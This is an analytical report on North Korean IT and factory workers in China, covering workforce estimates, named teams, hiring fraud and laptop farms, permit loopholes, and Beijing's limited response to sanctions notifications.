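The earnings estimate covers all of 2024, but the headcount is for early 2025, so the headcount leaves out people who earned money in 2024 before China sent them home that year. This probably explains only a little of the gap, because closing it at the estimates' midpoints would take about 2,400 extra people working all year.

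**There might be more workers than the MSMT counted.** At $10,000 a month each, it would take about 2,900 to 6,700 people to earn $350 to $800 million a year. One Ukrainian facilitator, arrested in Poland in 2024, had supported at least 300 North Korean IT workers by himself. That would be between a tenth and a fifth of the MSMT's total, a surprisingly large share for one person.

The income estimate might be too high, or it might include money from other sources. Some workers also sell stolen data or pass jobs on to subcontractors, and it is unclear how the governments count this income.

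An undercount seems the most likely main explanation, though an inflated income estimate would produce the same gap. In China alone, 1,000 to 1,500 workers earning $4,000 to $10,000 a month would bring in roughly $50 million to $180 million a year. This wide range is based on the best-documented numbers.

### Five teams in China

The MSMT describes five China-based teams in some detail:

| Team | Location | Parent organisation | Main known work |
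|---|---|---|---|
| Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation (KMCTC) | Shenyang and Dandong | Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry | Programming, mostly for American clients |
| Kyonghung Information Technology Exchange Company | Fengcheng, part of Dandong | Office 39 | Gambling websites |
| Shenyang GeumpungRi Network Technology | Shenyang | Chinyong, a North Korean IT company | IT work of unspecified kinds |
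| Dalian Shepherd Boy Animation Studio | Dalian | Not stated | Animation |
| Ryugyong Technology Company | China, city not stated | Munitions Industry Department | Programming and buying parts for drones |

KMCTC, the company with the thirteen workers described above, has two addresses, a flat in Shenyang and a tempered-glass factory in Dandong. The workers pretended to come from countries including Argentina, Vietnam, Bosnia and Egypt, and most charged between $25 and $50 an hour. A full-time job at $35 an hour pays about $6,100 a month, so a worker at that rate needs two jobs to meet a $10,000 quota.

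North Korea seems to send people out in batches. Five of KMCTC's men were born in 1993 and have passports that expire on the same day, with numbers that differ by no more than five. They may have been classmates.

KMCTC's workers have deceived a Chinese organisation as well as foreign ones. In October and November 2023 they fraudulently got jobs at a regional hospital network in China, according to one of the MSMT's governments. This put the hospitals' systems and patient data at risk, although the MSMT doesn't report any theft or damage. The company also looked for other Chinese contracts, including in sensitive industries.

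Kyonghung has fifteen members, who live in the dormitory of a clothing factory that employs about 800 other North Koreans. They work in groups of four, dividing up tasks such as designing the site, managing user accounts and tracking payments. Kyonghung typically charges $5,000 to build a gambling website and $2,000 to $5,000 a month to maintain it. Each member has a quota of $10,000 a month, so a group of four would need between eight and twenty sites to meet its combined quota from maintenance fees alone.

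Kyonghung's workers have also copied people's account information from clients' databases and sold it, and they have promoted gambling sites for criminal organisations. Some posed as Chinese citizens by pasting their own portraits onto pictures of real identity cards. The director, Kim Kwang Myong, has ties to the RGB, according to the MSMT, even though the company belongs to Office 39. His ties could mean that Kyonghung does some intelligence work, but nothing in the published description of its business involves spying.

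Little is public about GeumpungRi's clients, but the MSMT gives an address for the team in Shenyang and lists its bank cards, which come from at least six Chinese banks. GeumpungRi's parent company, Chinyong, also runs teams in Russia. Chinyong's representative in Vladivostok, Kim Sang Man, has been involved in paying IT workers there, in Shenyang and in Dubai, so a team in one country may depend on a manager in another.

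The MSMT counts the animators in Dalian as IT workers because they draw with software and earn money abroad. A badly configured North Korean server let analysts at 38 North see the files of animators who had worked on projects for companies including Amazon, HBO Max and several Japanese studios. The animators hid their nationality, and Chinese contacts passed on instructions and comments. The files also linked the Dalian studio to this work, and a government in the MSMT used that link to locate the studio. But the files don't show where each animator was working, and some may have been in Pyongyang.

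The studio's workers also had contact with known North Korean hackers and used many of the same facilitators, including a Chinese citizen who let others open and verify accounts in his name. These links don't make the animators hackers, but police who investigated that man might find both groups.

Ryugyong has operated in China since at least 2012. In 2025 its workers held jobs at more than eight companies in the United States, Canada, India, the Netherlands and Ireland. Of the five teams, it has the most direct connection to weapons. Its staff tried to buy propellers, batteries and cameras for drones in or through China, and had diagrams of missile guidance circuits and shipping lists for precision bearings. The MSMT thinks the IT team's earnings probably paid for some of this buying.

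Almost all of these details come from unnamed governments, as does much of the evidence about hackers. But Chinese police could visit the address of a flat or factory dormitory, or check a list of passports, much more easily than they could check a claim about an anonymous hacker's location.

### From a false name to a payment

*PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, by the security company Recorded Future, shows the daily work of North Korean IT workers, whom the company calls PurpleDelta. Its analysts studied screen recordings, chat messages and documents from several groups of workers who they think were probably in China. Many of the workers had ties to Shenyang.

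There is good evidence that the workers were North Korean. Parts of two passwords looked random but spelled "my mother" and "Chollima", a mythical horse, when typed on a Korean keyboard. A South Korean or an ethnic Korean from China could have chosen those passwords, but some of the workers also checked the time in Pyongyang.

The workers' professional profiles, social media and computers pointed to Shenyang. One had added Chinese public holidays to a calendar, and the group used a VPN popular for getting past China's internet controls. No single piece of this evidence is conclusive, but the workers mostly pretended to live in the United States, many of them in Florida, and had no obvious reason to plant signs of Shenyang on their own computers.

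**Getting an identity.** To get a job, a worker needs an identity that will pass a client's checks. Some workers invent a person, using a computer-generated face and a forged identity document. Others buy or rent the account of someone who has already passed the checks. The MSMT found that Ukrainian brokers sell a set of verified accounts for about $120 to $160. At $35 an hour, a worker earns that in around four hours. The MSMT suggests that workers like Ukrainian names because Western employers may want to help Ukrainians after Russia's invasion.

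Recorded Future found at least 22 fake personas across the groups it studied. The workers created a customised version of ChatGPT for each persona to answer interview questions in character and keep the life story consistent.

Workers apply through job sites, freelance platforms and social networks. Between late 2024 and early 2025, one of the groups Recorded Future described applied to more than 1,100 companies, about 80 percent of them in North America. The workers could send 60 or more applications a day and kept spreadsheets of who had applied where. They sometimes applied for the same position under several names.

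In interviews, the workers used software to transcribe the questions, pasted them into ChatGPT and read out the answers, even when they were wrong. The analysts concluded that the workers had poor English, little knowledge of the subject, or both. Even so, Recorded Future believes that workers across these groups were employed by at least ten organisations, including some in AI and finance. If all ten jobs came from the 1,100 applications, the success rate would be about one percent, which at 60 applications a day would soon lead to a job.

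An employer that thinks its new programmer lives in Florida will send a work laptop to an American address. A facilitator there receives it, puts it online and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. Investigators call a home full of these laptops a "laptop farm". An Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, pleaded guilty in 2025 to running one, and her scheme affected more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million for her and North Korea, according to the MSMT.

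Employers often get the workers' location wrong because the work laptop is in the United States. It connects from an ordinary home, so its IP address raises no suspicion.

One worker may hold several jobs at once. Recorded Future saw a worker employed at an AI company as "Patrick" attend an interview at another company as "Michael Brown", with Patrick's email and chat still open. Workers also help each other. During a staff meeting, one received a message from a helper who would be away for a birthday and advised picking an easy assignment in the meantime.

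Many of the workers can program, but they are unreliable employees. In one recording, a manager praised a worker's code but complained about poor communication and a last-minute absence. Recorded Future found that workers put getting new jobs ahead of attending meetings for the ones they had, which makes sense if they expect to lose each job before long.

Clients pay the workers through bank or online payment accounts in other people's names. The money then often goes to people in China with no obvious connection to the job, or the worker has someone convert it into cryptocurrency. According to the MSMT, workers probably keep some of these conversions below about $5,000 to $6,000 a day to avoid attention.

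Cash handlers in China then move the money on. In late 2023 Yu Pu Ung, a North Korean bank representative in Shenyang, processed almost $4 million on Chinese bank cards for North Koreans, including an IT worker from the munitions department's 313 General Bureau. In January 2025 he helped launder Ryugyong's earnings.

The MSMT says workers may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent of their gross income. For example, a worker might earn $6,100 a month at $35 an hour and pay 10 percent to the owner of a borrowed account, the share that some workers in Recorded Future's research offered. The account owner would get $610, the worker would keep about $300 to $610, and around $5,000 would go to managers, partners and the North Korean state.

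Since late October 2024, recently dismissed workers have increasingly threatened to publish companies' data and source code or give it to competitors, according to an analysis by the security company Mandiant for the MSMT. In a case Recorded Future observed, an employer locked a laptop remotely, and the worker told the facilitator to reinstall the operating system and sell the laptop.

### Life inside the teams

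Former workers describe long hours and close confinement. In Asia Business Daily's *North Korean Defector Reveals*, a man called Jinsu says that during several years in China he was forbidden to go outside and couldn't exercise. He targeted American companies because they paid more.

Jinsu also says that colleagues with good English usually handled the applications and that face-to-face interviews were rare. The workers in Recorded Future's videos often appeared on camera and used ChatGPT to make up for their poor English. The difference may be that Jinsu did more freelance work, where clients ask fewer questions. Methods have probably changed too, because employers have learned to distrust applicants who refuse to turn on a camera.

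Asia Business Daily's *BBC "North Korean Workers in China Exploited by North Korean Authorities"* reports that the BBC verified emails from a software developer who was still working in northeastern China. The developer described working 12 to 14 hours a day, six days a week, and suffering from chronic insomnia. That is 72 to 84 hours a week, about as long as someone charging $35 an hour would need to work to meet the quota.

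The developer was writing to Ko Young-hwan, an adviser to South Korea's unification minister, and the South Korean government has an interest in publicising such complaints. People who flee or secretly contact South Korea are also likely to be unhappier than those who don't. But the accounts are consistent with each other and with the arithmetic.

The work still attracts people. In *Far from home*, part of a series based on former workers' experiences, Kim and Reddy (2026) write that it offers young North Koreans with technical skills a chance to earn money that few other careers at home can match. A worker who brings in $10,000 a month and keeps 5 to 10 percent would earn $500 to $1,000. Living abroad also made it easier to see foreign media, which Jinsu says convinced him that something was wrong in North Korea. North Korea's Ministry of State Security helps to deter defections from some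 of the teams, according to the MSMT.

### American charges and sanctions

US prosecutors have charged several groups with links to China. The largest case by income concerns Yanbian Silverstar, a North Korean-controlled company in China, and its sister company in Russia, Volasys Silverstar. ITPro's *US charges 14 members of North Korean IT worker scam* reports that 14 North Koreans who allegedly worked for them were charged in federal court in St. Louis. The scheme allegedly made $88 million in six years, and managers ordered some of the 14 to earn at least $10,000 a month. At $10,000 a month each, about 120 people would have to work for all six years to earn $88 million, so the defendants were probably only a small part of the workforce.

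In January 2025 prosecutors charged two more North Koreans, Jin Sung-il and Pak Jin-Song, who the MSMT says lived in China. They and three facilitators allegedly obtained work from more than 64 American companies, which paid over $943,000 in salaries. The US Department of Justice said the companies then spent more than $1 million checking and repairing their systems.

The US Treasury has also sanctioned people who handle the teams' money, including Chinyong's Kim Sang Man in May 2023 and Yu Pu Ung in March 2024. The MSMT found that Yu was still moving money in Shenyang in early 2025, despite the sanctions.

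American police have had more success against the facilitators they can reach. In June 2025 they took action in 16 states and seized 29 financial accounts and about 200 computers (US Department of Justice, *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions*). In September 2026 they searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices (Greig 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*).

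On 13 October 2026, the Justice Department announced the Texas searches and charges against 14 people. Several were Chinese or North Korean, but the police arrested only two, both Americans. According to IANS's *US busts North Korean IT network, 14 charged* (2026), the scheme in the indictment ran from 2019 until about July 2025 and allegedly took more than $3 million from about 70 companies. That is not much money for so many victims, since four people earning $10,000 a month would have made about as much over the same period.

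## How did the workers stay on after the December 2019 deadline?

China stopped issuing most new work permits to North Koreans in 2017 and reported that more than half of its North Korean workers went home in 2018. But others stayed past the deadline of 22 December 2019, or arrived shortly before it, on permits meant for study, training or visits. When North Korea closed its border in early 2020 because of the pandemic, those still in China were stuck for more than three years. Since the border reopened in August 2023, thousands have gone home and thousands more have arrived.

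### Departures before the deadline

The State Administration of Foreign Experts Affairs was the central agency in charge of foreigners' work permits. On 22 September 2017, eleven days after Resolution 2375, it suspended new permits for North Koreans unless they already had a signed contract, according to China's report to the United Nations (2017). In February 2018 it ruled that the permits of North Koreans earning income in China could not run beyond 22 December 2019, according to China's next report (2018). Under these rules, no North Korean should have held a valid Chinese work permit after that date.

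In a one-page interim report from March 2019, China wrote that in 2018 it had repatriated "more than half" of the North Koreans earning income there. It gave no numbers and asked the UN sanctions committee not to make the report public. Reuters saw the report, and the South China Morning Post carried the story in *China sent home more than half of its North Korean workers* (2019).

China reported sending home more than half of its North Korean workers, so it didn't have to explain further to the Security Council, but outsiders couldn't check the claim. Other countries gave more detail. Russia reported that the number of North Koreans with valid work permits fell from 30,023 to 11,490 during 2018, and Poland reported a fall from 451 workers to 37.

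The United States estimated that about 50,000 North Korean workers were in China. If that was right, more than 25,000 of them left in 2018. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia China told to send North Korean workers home by weekend*, published just before the deadline, attributed about 80 percent of all repatriations in the interim UN reports to Russia. The number of workers in Russia fell by 18,533, which would leave only about 4,600 repatriations for the rest of the world. The count probably left China out because China had given no number.

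Some employers were preparing to keep their North Korean staff past the deadline. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020) describes a three-year contract that a food company in Shandong province signed in 2019. The workers would regularly leave China and come back, which avoided the need for work visas, and the company agreed to pay for their repeated visa applications. The Panel got this information from a member state, and the company didn't answer the Panel's questions.

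The same investigators reported a new IT team. According to a member state, a company called Shenyang Yueli Decoration hired five North Korean developers in May 2019, twenty months after China suspended new permits. They were to build artificial intelligence software and hardware. Their North Korean employer reportedly answered to the Academy of National Defense Science, which is under UN sanctions. This company didn't reply to the Panel either.

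China filed its final report on 20 March 2020, two days early. The sanctions committee still hadn't published it by September 2022, according to *North Korean Workers Officially Dispatched to China & Russia*, a study for an American human rights group (Scarlatoiu, Ha and Lee, 2022). The committee's chair told member states in a briefing that it had received only 56 final reports by June 2020 (United Nations, 2020).

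### The closed border

North Korean workers remained in China after the deadline. Scarlatoiu and colleagues cite a South Korean newspaper report from 23 December 2019, the day after the deadline, that most North Korean restaurants in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenyang and Dandong were operating normally. Some had switched to Chinese staff, but others still employed North Koreans, as did factories in Dandong and other northern cities.

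The pandemic explains much of what happened after December 2019, but not why those people were still there that month, when North Korea hadn't yet closed its border. In April 2020, according to an unnamed source, North Korea ordered its workers in Liaoning and Jilin, the two provinces along most of the border, to stay until at least the end of the year. China could hardly send people back to a country that refused to admit them, although Resolution 2397 has no exception for a closed border.

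Maiko Takeuchi, a member of the UN Panel, acknowledged in May 2020 that the closure might have delayed returns, UPI (2020) reported. But she suspected China and Russia of using the pandemic as an excuse. Both could be true, because the closure prevented China from repatriating the workers but didn't oblige Chinese companies to keep employing them. According to a draft Panel report described in NK News' *North Koreans continue to work abroad in violation of UN sanctions*, Chinese and Russian companies employed a "significant number" of North Koreans throughout 2020 and 2021.

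Letting them work was arguably humane, since they couldn't leave and would otherwise have had no income. But many apparently went unpaid. The Week's *North Korea's stranded migrant workers* cites an estimate by Cho Han-bum, a South Korean researcher, that about 2,500 workers were owed $10 million, or $4,000 each. Workers reportedly rioted at 15 factories in northeastern China after learning that their wages had gone towards weapons.

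### Returns and new arrivals

More than 300 workers went home from Dandong in the last week of August 2023, as the border reopened, according to The Korea Times (2023). The MSMT estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 returned between 2023 and 2025. They included the IT workers whom China sent back in 2024. Reports in July 2024 said Beijing had demanded the return of every North Korean worker. China rejected those reports, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China dismisses allegations of demanding all North Korean workers' return as "fiction"*.

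New workers were soon arriving as well. Most public accounts of their journeys come from Daily NK, a news site in Seoul that relies on unnamed sources in North Korea and China:

- On 28 and 29 August 2024, buses brought 500 workers to Hunchun in Jilin, reportedly the first new group since the pandemic. The Korea Daily's *North Korea dispatches 500 workers to China for first time since pandemic* attributes this to a local source who spoke to Radio Free Asia.
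- In October 2024 more than 150 people crossed from the North Korean city of Hyesan to work in garment factories, seafood plants and restaurants, according to Daily NK's *North Korea ships 150 workers through Hyesan to jobs in China* (2024).
- In late August 2025 about 100 IT workers arrived in Dandong, Daily NK reported.
- Between 10 and 12 October 2025, groups of 40 to 50 went to seafood plants in Dandong and nearby Donggang, according to The Insider's *North Korea sends 100 IT specialists to China for first time*, which summarises Daily NK's reporting.
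- On 12 April 2026 about 200 workers crossed into Dandong by bus, according to Daily NK (2026).
- From mid-June to mid-July 2026 about 10,000 people crossed the same bridge, according to Daily NK's *North Korea sends 10,000 workers to China in a month* (2026).

Some details in the report about IT workers are weak. As The Insider summarises it, the 100 men formed about ten teams of fifteen, which would make 150. It also says North Korean IT teams generally avoided Dandong before the pandemic, but in 2019 a member state told the UN Panel of Experts that the Korea Computer Center, a North Korean IT organisation, was using a front company there. A new deployment is still plausible, and 100 people would be a noticeable addition to the IT workers already in China.

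The MSMT estimates that about 10,000 new workers of all kinds arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. In September 2026 it put the total number in China at 20,000 to 70,000 and expected more to come. These figures also give a rough idea of how many there were when the border reopened:

Workers in 2023 = workers now + returns − arrivals

Low estimate: 20,000 + 10,000 − 10,000 = 20,000

High estimate: 70,000 + 20,000 − 10,000 = 80,000

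This leaves out arrivals in 2023, in 2024 and after January 2026, so the true numbers for 2023 may be somewhat lower. Still, new arrivals have replaced at least half, and perhaps all, of the workers who left.

The calculation is also a check on China's report for 2018. If China had 50,000 workers and sent home more than half, fewer than 25,000 remained at the end of that year, and hardly anyone could enter from early 2020 until 2023. A figure near 20,000 for 2023 would fit China's report. A much higher one would mean that many workers arrived in 2019, that China had started with far more than 50,000, or that its report was wrong. Even the lowest figure means that thousands of people stayed past the deadline for all of them to leave.

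If Daily NK is right about the summer of 2026, as many workers came in one month as the MSMT counted in a year. Its source said that 20,000 more would arrive by early September and that contracts already covered over 50,000 people. These figures need caution because another source told Daily NK that Dandong alone had once held 70,000 to 80,000 North Korean workers, well above the US estimate for all of China.

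The evidence that the new workers exist is better than the evidence that there are so many of them. Radio Free Asia's *Internal ledgers show how Pyongyang steals wages from its workers in China* (2026) describes a May 2025 contract between a clothing company in Liaoning and a North Korean labour agency. The broadcaster, which the US Congress created, also obtained the agency's accounts and videos of North Koreans at work. The contract sets monthly rates for managers, interpreters, "assistants" and skilled workers. According to Radio Free Asia, the assistants are agents of North Korea's security ministry.

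### Permits for trainees, students and visitors

Since China no longer gives North Koreans ordinary work permits, employers use other kinds of permission. Reporters and investigators have described several:

| Permit | Official purpose | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial trainee status | Learning a skill or production process | Factory jobs |
| Border pass | Travel within a limited area, without a visa | Jobs near the border, sometimes with a daily commute |
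| Student visa | Study | Restaurant and factory work |
| Visitor visa | Short visits | Work, with regular trips out of China to renew it |

According to the news agency ASIAPRESS (2020), the border pass looks like a passport and goes to residents of the North Korean border region. Unlike a tourist visa, the pass allows its holder to work. ASIAPRESS also reported the use of entertainment visas.

Trainee status seems to have become the main way around the deadline. Scarlatoiu and colleagues cite a report of several hundred North Koreans working in China as trainees in 2018. By July 2026, Daily NK's source described most of the 10,000 new arrivals as trainees.

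Some of these workers may receive real training, but the contract that Radio Free Asia obtained provides for only two months of it. During that period, the Chinese company pays 1,500 yuan a month for each worker, compared with 3,500 yuan for a skilled worker. After the two months, they do ordinary factory work, whatever permit they hold.

A trainee permit might help China argue that it has respected Resolution 2375's ban on new work authorizations, but it makes no difference under Resolution 2397. Some of the arrangements also break Chinese law. When a member state alleged that 2,000 North Koreans had recently entered China on visitor visas to work, China told the UN Panel of Experts that it couldn't verify the claim. It added that earning money on a tourist visa was illegal and that it would act on "hard evidence".

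### Who lets them in?

North Korean trading companies and Chinese employers used to arrange the placements between themselves. Now they must tell the local government in advance how many workers are coming, and nobody may cross without its approval, according to a source in Daily NK's July 2026 report. The source thought the central government probably knew about the traffic but was content to leave it to local officials.

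That account comes from one unnamed person, and the part about Beijing is a guess. Someone who handles the paperwork in Dandong might know which local office stamps it without knowing what ministers in Beijing have decided.

Earlier reporting shows that Chinese authorities sometimes refuse to admit North Korean workers. In January, probably of 2026, a garment factory in Liaoning applied to bring in about 100 North Korean women as industrial trainees. Such applications had succeeded before for groups of up to 30, but this time the authorities rejected the application, citing UN sanctions, Daily NK reported. Several other factories then gave up similar plans. Daily NK attributes the refusal to "local authorities" in one place and to "the Chinese government" in another, so it isn't clear who made the decision.

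Local officials also remove workers who attract attention. In September 2024 China expelled a factory's entire North Korean workforce after one of them wandered around Dandong without permission, according to The Korea Daily's *China expels North Korean workers despite signs of improving relations*.

The January refusal is hard to reconcile with the arrival of 10,000 people six months later, unless one of the reports is wrong or the policy changed. A policy change is quite possible. *China-North Korea transit relaunch points to better ties* (Huh, 2026) reported that passenger trains between Beijing and Pyongyang resumed on 13 March 2026 after more than six years. President Xi Jinping then visited Pyongyang in June. If admissions rose because relations between the two governments improved, local officials were probably following some signal from the central government, even if nobody wrote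 it down.

Beijing probably knows about the traffic too. The workers cross at official checkpoints, where national agencies run customs and border inspection. In Daily NK's *Chinese officials ramp up scrutiny of N. Korean workers' luggage*, a source describes customs officers searching workers on their way home and confiscating large amounts of cash. In the summer of 2026, the buses reportedly crossed at around 5 a.m., in convoys of about ten with 50 people on each bus. Most of Dandong's residents might not have noticed them at that hour, but border officers still checked the workers' papers.

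China's central government very probably knows that North Korean workers are entering in large numbers. It is still unknown whether Beijing approves each year's total, gives local governments general permission, or simply doesn't object.

### How many of them are IT workers?

IT workers are a small minority of the North Koreans working in China. The MSMT counted 1,000 to 1,500 of them in early 2025, and its estimate for workers of all kinds, published in September 2026, is 20,000 to 70,000:

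Lowest share: 1,000 ÷ 70,000 ≈ 1.4%

Highest share: 1,500 ÷ 20,000 = 7.5%

The MSMT published the two estimates about a year apart, and the number of workers may have changed a lot in between. The MSMT may also have missed many IT workers, since their estimated earnings seem too high for the number it reported. But even if there were twice as many IT workers as it estimated, they would make up no more than 15 percent of the total.

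Their share of the money is much larger. The Liaoning contract values a skilled factory worker at 3,500 yuan, or about $525 a month, while the records of IT teams suggest $4,000 to $10,000:

| | IT workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Number in China | 1,000 to 1,500 | About 20,000 to 70,000 |
| Monthly income per person | $4,000 to $10,000 | About $525 |
| Yearly income | About $50 to $180 million | About $126 to $441 million |

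On these figures, IT workers bring in between a tenth and three-fifths of what North Koreans earn in China. The factory wage used here comes from a single contract. The agency's own accounts show income of only 2,600 yuan a month for each worker, and using that figure would make the IT workers' share larger.

Most of China's breach of Resolution 2397 is therefore factory labour under written contracts. The CECC, a US congressional commission on China, reports that the practice is especially common in Liaoning and lists six cities there, including Dandong and Dalian. Since officials let in thousands of garment and seafood workers, the presence of a thousand or so programmers is weak evidence that China makes an exception for IT work, let alone for hacking.

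Officials may not always know which of the workers are programmers. Kyonghung's website builders, for example, live in the dormitory of a large clothing factory. A local government could approve such a factory's whole list of trainees without noticing the programmers on it. A team that rents a flat in Shenyang would be harder to overlook, because it has no factory work to explain why the North Koreans are there.

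## What has Beijing said and done about them?

China says it deals with foreigners who break its laws, and it told the UN Panel of Experts it would act against illegal North Korean workers if it had hard evidence. Since 2023 other governments have given China names, addresses and bank details, but according to the MSMT, China did not indicate that it acted on them. It did send some IT workers home in 2024, and in 2025 its police reportedly arrested one on suspicion of stealing Chinese military secrets.

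### China's public position

China's general position is that it handles illegal or criminal activities by foreigners on its soil "in accordance with the law" and protects their lawful rights. The Foreign Ministry's official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 4, 2026* (2026), records Guo giving this answer to a journalist who asked about 52 Singaporeans whom police had arrested in Guangxi over a suspected pyramid scheme. When the journalist asked for more, Guo referred the question to the "competent authorities". On its face, the same principle covers a programmer in Dandong who uses a forged identity card, though Guo wasn't talking about North Koreans.

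In its answer to the UN Panel about North Koreans working on visitor visas, China accepted the rule but disputed the facts. It also promised to act on hard evidence. Outsiders can use that promise to judge what China did later, when other governments offered more detail than an allegation about 2,000 unnamed people.

In July 2024, China publicly dismissed reports that it had demanded the return of every North Korean worker. Yet according to the MSMT, China repeatedly repatriated groups of workers that year to reduce the North Korean workforce. Both can be true, since China could send some workers home without demanding that all of them leave. But anyone who relied on its public statements that summer would have underestimated what it was doing.

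China's 2021 statement on cyberspace is still the most relevant Chinese text on hacking. Under it, a state's duty to prevent harmful use of its territory begins when its government knows about that use, so it matters what other governments told Beijing and when.

### North Korea's denials

North Korea says its workers abroad are doing nothing unlawful. On 21 September 2026, five days after the MSMT published its report on overseas labour, a foreign ministry spokesperson responded through KCNA, the state news agency. In the statement, quoted in 조's *북, ‘노동자 불법파견’ 보고서 반발…“조작·국제사회 우롱* (2026) for the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, the spokesperson accused the MSMT of fabricating its report, picking on routine economic cooperation that benefits both sides, and presenting lawful dealings as unlawful. The ministry also said that it wouldn't tolerate attempts to curb North Korea's cooperation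 with other countries and that no new sanctions could block the country's development, according to Reuters' *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports* (2026).

In these passages the ministry objects to the label "illegal" more than to the claim that North Koreans work abroad. In 2018 it used a different defence, saying that Park Jin Hyok did not exist. The defence here is more sensible, because it is hard to deny that thousands of people are crossing a bridge by bus. If China wants the labour and North Korea wants the money, both governments may well see the arrangement as ordinary trade. But China voted for Resolution 2397, which has no exception for work that suits both governments.

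In January 2026 the eleven MSMT governments led a session at UN headquarters in New York on their earlier report about North Korean hackers and IT workers, where US officials criticised China and Russia for protecting North Korea. North Korea's UN mission replied by attacking the United States for leaving UN organisations "at random" and for its use of force, according to The Record's *More than 40 countries impacted by North Korea IT worker scams*. In the passages The Record quotes, the mission doesn't address the claims about IT workers or stolen cryptocurrency.

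### What other governments told Beijing

The MSMT says its members have given China "actionable information" on several occasions since 2023 about people who turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash. It lists what they handed over:

- For Ye Dinrong and Tan Yongzhi, the two employees of a Shenzhen company, China received photographs, identity cards, bank account details and their employer's location.
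- For Zhang Yujun, the trader who allegedly paid money into Jon Chang Hyok's account in Dandong, it received a name and a bank account number.
- For Wu Huihui, a trader who allegedly turned millions of dollars in cryptocurrency into yuan for hackers, it received a photograph, passport details, six bank accounts and evidence of more than a dozen illicit transactions.
- For Cheng Hung Man, a trader in Hong Kong who worked with Wu, it received a name, a passport and a former address.

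In 2024 one MSMT member also told China about four IT delegations: KMCTC, GeumpungRi, the animation studio in Dalian and one belonging to North Korea's State Informatization Bureau. The list doesn't include Kyonghung, the maker of gambling websites, or Ryugyong, the company that tried to buy drone parts. Members may have told China about those two separately, since the MSMT says only that most of its China-related information had gone to Beijing in 2024.

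The same year, a member gave China a file on Yu Pu Ung, the North Korean banker in Shenyang. The file contained addresses, passport information, bank account details and evidence of transactions that, according to the MSMT, broke Chinese law and UN sanctions.

Some of this looks like the hard evidence China had asked for. Yu used cards from at least 15 Chinese banks, so police could have asked those banks for his records and checked the file against them. They could also have visited the addresses. The case against Zhang may have been weaker, because a name and an account number don't show where the money came from.

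Outsiders can't judge the quality of the files, though. The MSMT has published nearly all the details about the traders, but it doesn't explain how its members linked each account to North Korea, and they may not have explained it to China either. Chinese officials also had reason to be wary of intelligence from the United States and its allies. Still, any distrust was a reason to check the bank accounts, which China can do on its own.

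It is hard to argue that China's government didn't know about the people named in these notifications. The MSMT doesn't say which ministry received the files, so the police in Shenyang may never have seen them. But China's duties under the UN resolutions apply to the whole state, and China is responsible for passing the files to the right police station.

### Does "did not indicate" mean "did not act"?

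The MSMT says in nearly the same words of both the traders and the four delegations that China did not indicate that it took any action in response. The governments either got no reply or got one that didn't mention any action. China could still have questioned a trader, closed an account or sent a team home without telling them.

How much this silence reveals depends on how likely China would be to report back if it had acted:

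Chance that China acted = a × (1 − t) ÷ [a × (1 − t) + (1 − a)]

Here *a* is the chance that China acted, as estimated before waiting for a reply, and *t* is the chance that it would tell the government that supplied the information about any action it took. Suppose *a* is 50 percent. If *t* is 90 percent, hearing nothing lowers the chance that China acted to about 9 percent. If *t* is 20 percent, the chance falls only to about 44 percent. These numbers are made up, but silence is much weaker evidence of inaction when a government rarely reports back.

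China is probably closer to the second case. It has no duty to report to the MSMT. Publicity about arrests would also embarrass North Korea, which is unlikely to announce them itself. In the Guangxi case, the journalist's question began with a statement from Singapore's foreign ministry, and the Chinese spokesperson would not name the charges.

The return of some IT workers in 2024 is an example of unannounced action, because the MSMT learned of it from a member government, not a Chinese statement. The MSMT doesn't say which teams these workers came from. Some may have belonged to the four delegations that China had just heard about, in which case China acted on the information. Or China may have been reducing the number of North Koreans generally and sent home a few programmers along with the factory workers.

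Of the people on the lists, Yu provides the strongest evidence against China. China received the file on him in 2024, but he was still laundering money in Shenyang in January 2025. Either China had left him alone, or its actions hadn't stopped him. The police may have been watching him to learn about his contacts, but nothing public suggests this.

Much less public information is available about the five currency traders. The latest dealings that the MSMT dates for any of them took place in 2022, before its members began passing names to China, so its report doesn't show whether the traders stopped, moved or carried on after that.

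The delegations fall in between. North Koreans were still doing animation work from China in 2025, the year after China learned about the Dalian studio. The published earnings for KMCTC stop in mid-2024, which could mean that the team broke up or only that the investigators' data ended there.

China therefore probably failed to stop Yu, and apparently didn't end animation work either. No Chinese action on the others is publicly known, but China may still have acted.

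### The reported arrest in 2025

The best-known case of Chinese police acting against a North Korean IT worker is the arrest, in spring 2025, of a worker who had allegedly stolen information about Chinese military technology. In its 2025 report, the MSMT dated the arrest to March and cited a *Newsweek* article from 8 May. In its 2026 report, as Greig quotes it, the MSMT gave the date as April and wrote that public security authorities had "reportedly" detained the worker for allegedly stealing military secrets.

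The two dates may refer to different events, such as the arrest and the first news of it, or one may be wrong. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also mentions the arrest but gives no sign of separate confirmation. All three accounts may rely on the same press reports.

The accusation is believable because KMCTC had looked for contracts in sensitive Chinese industries, and a programmer with access to a client's files could copy them. Greig also says the MSMT referred to several reports of IT workers arrested for alleged espionage, but he describes only this case in detail. The arrest probably happened, though no name, charge or court record is available to confirm it.

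If the reports are right, the victim was China's own military. The traders and Yu, by contrast, handled money that came mostly from foreign victims and employers. Zhang, for example, allegedly bought bitcoin in 2017 from a North Korean who had stolen more than $464,000 worth from someone in Germany.

However, China doesn't seem to have responded every time a Chinese organisation was the victim. In 2023, KMCTC's workers tricked a Chinese hospital network into hiring them. The MSMT reports no Chinese response, although one of its members told China about KMCTC the following year. It isn't clear whether the member mentioned the hospitals. In December 2024, hackers used fake meeting links to target James Tang of Fenbushi Capital, which the MSMT describes as a Chinese company. The MSMT doesn't say whether the Chinese authorities knew about that attempt.

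### Tighter controls and their limits

In 2025, China seems to have become more suspicious of IT workers in general. According to the MSMT, they faced stricter surveillance, and by July they were having trouble entering the country. One North Korean company tried to get residence permits from China's foreign ministry by presenting its programmers as employees of a trading company. Others tried to bring theirs in as garment workers.

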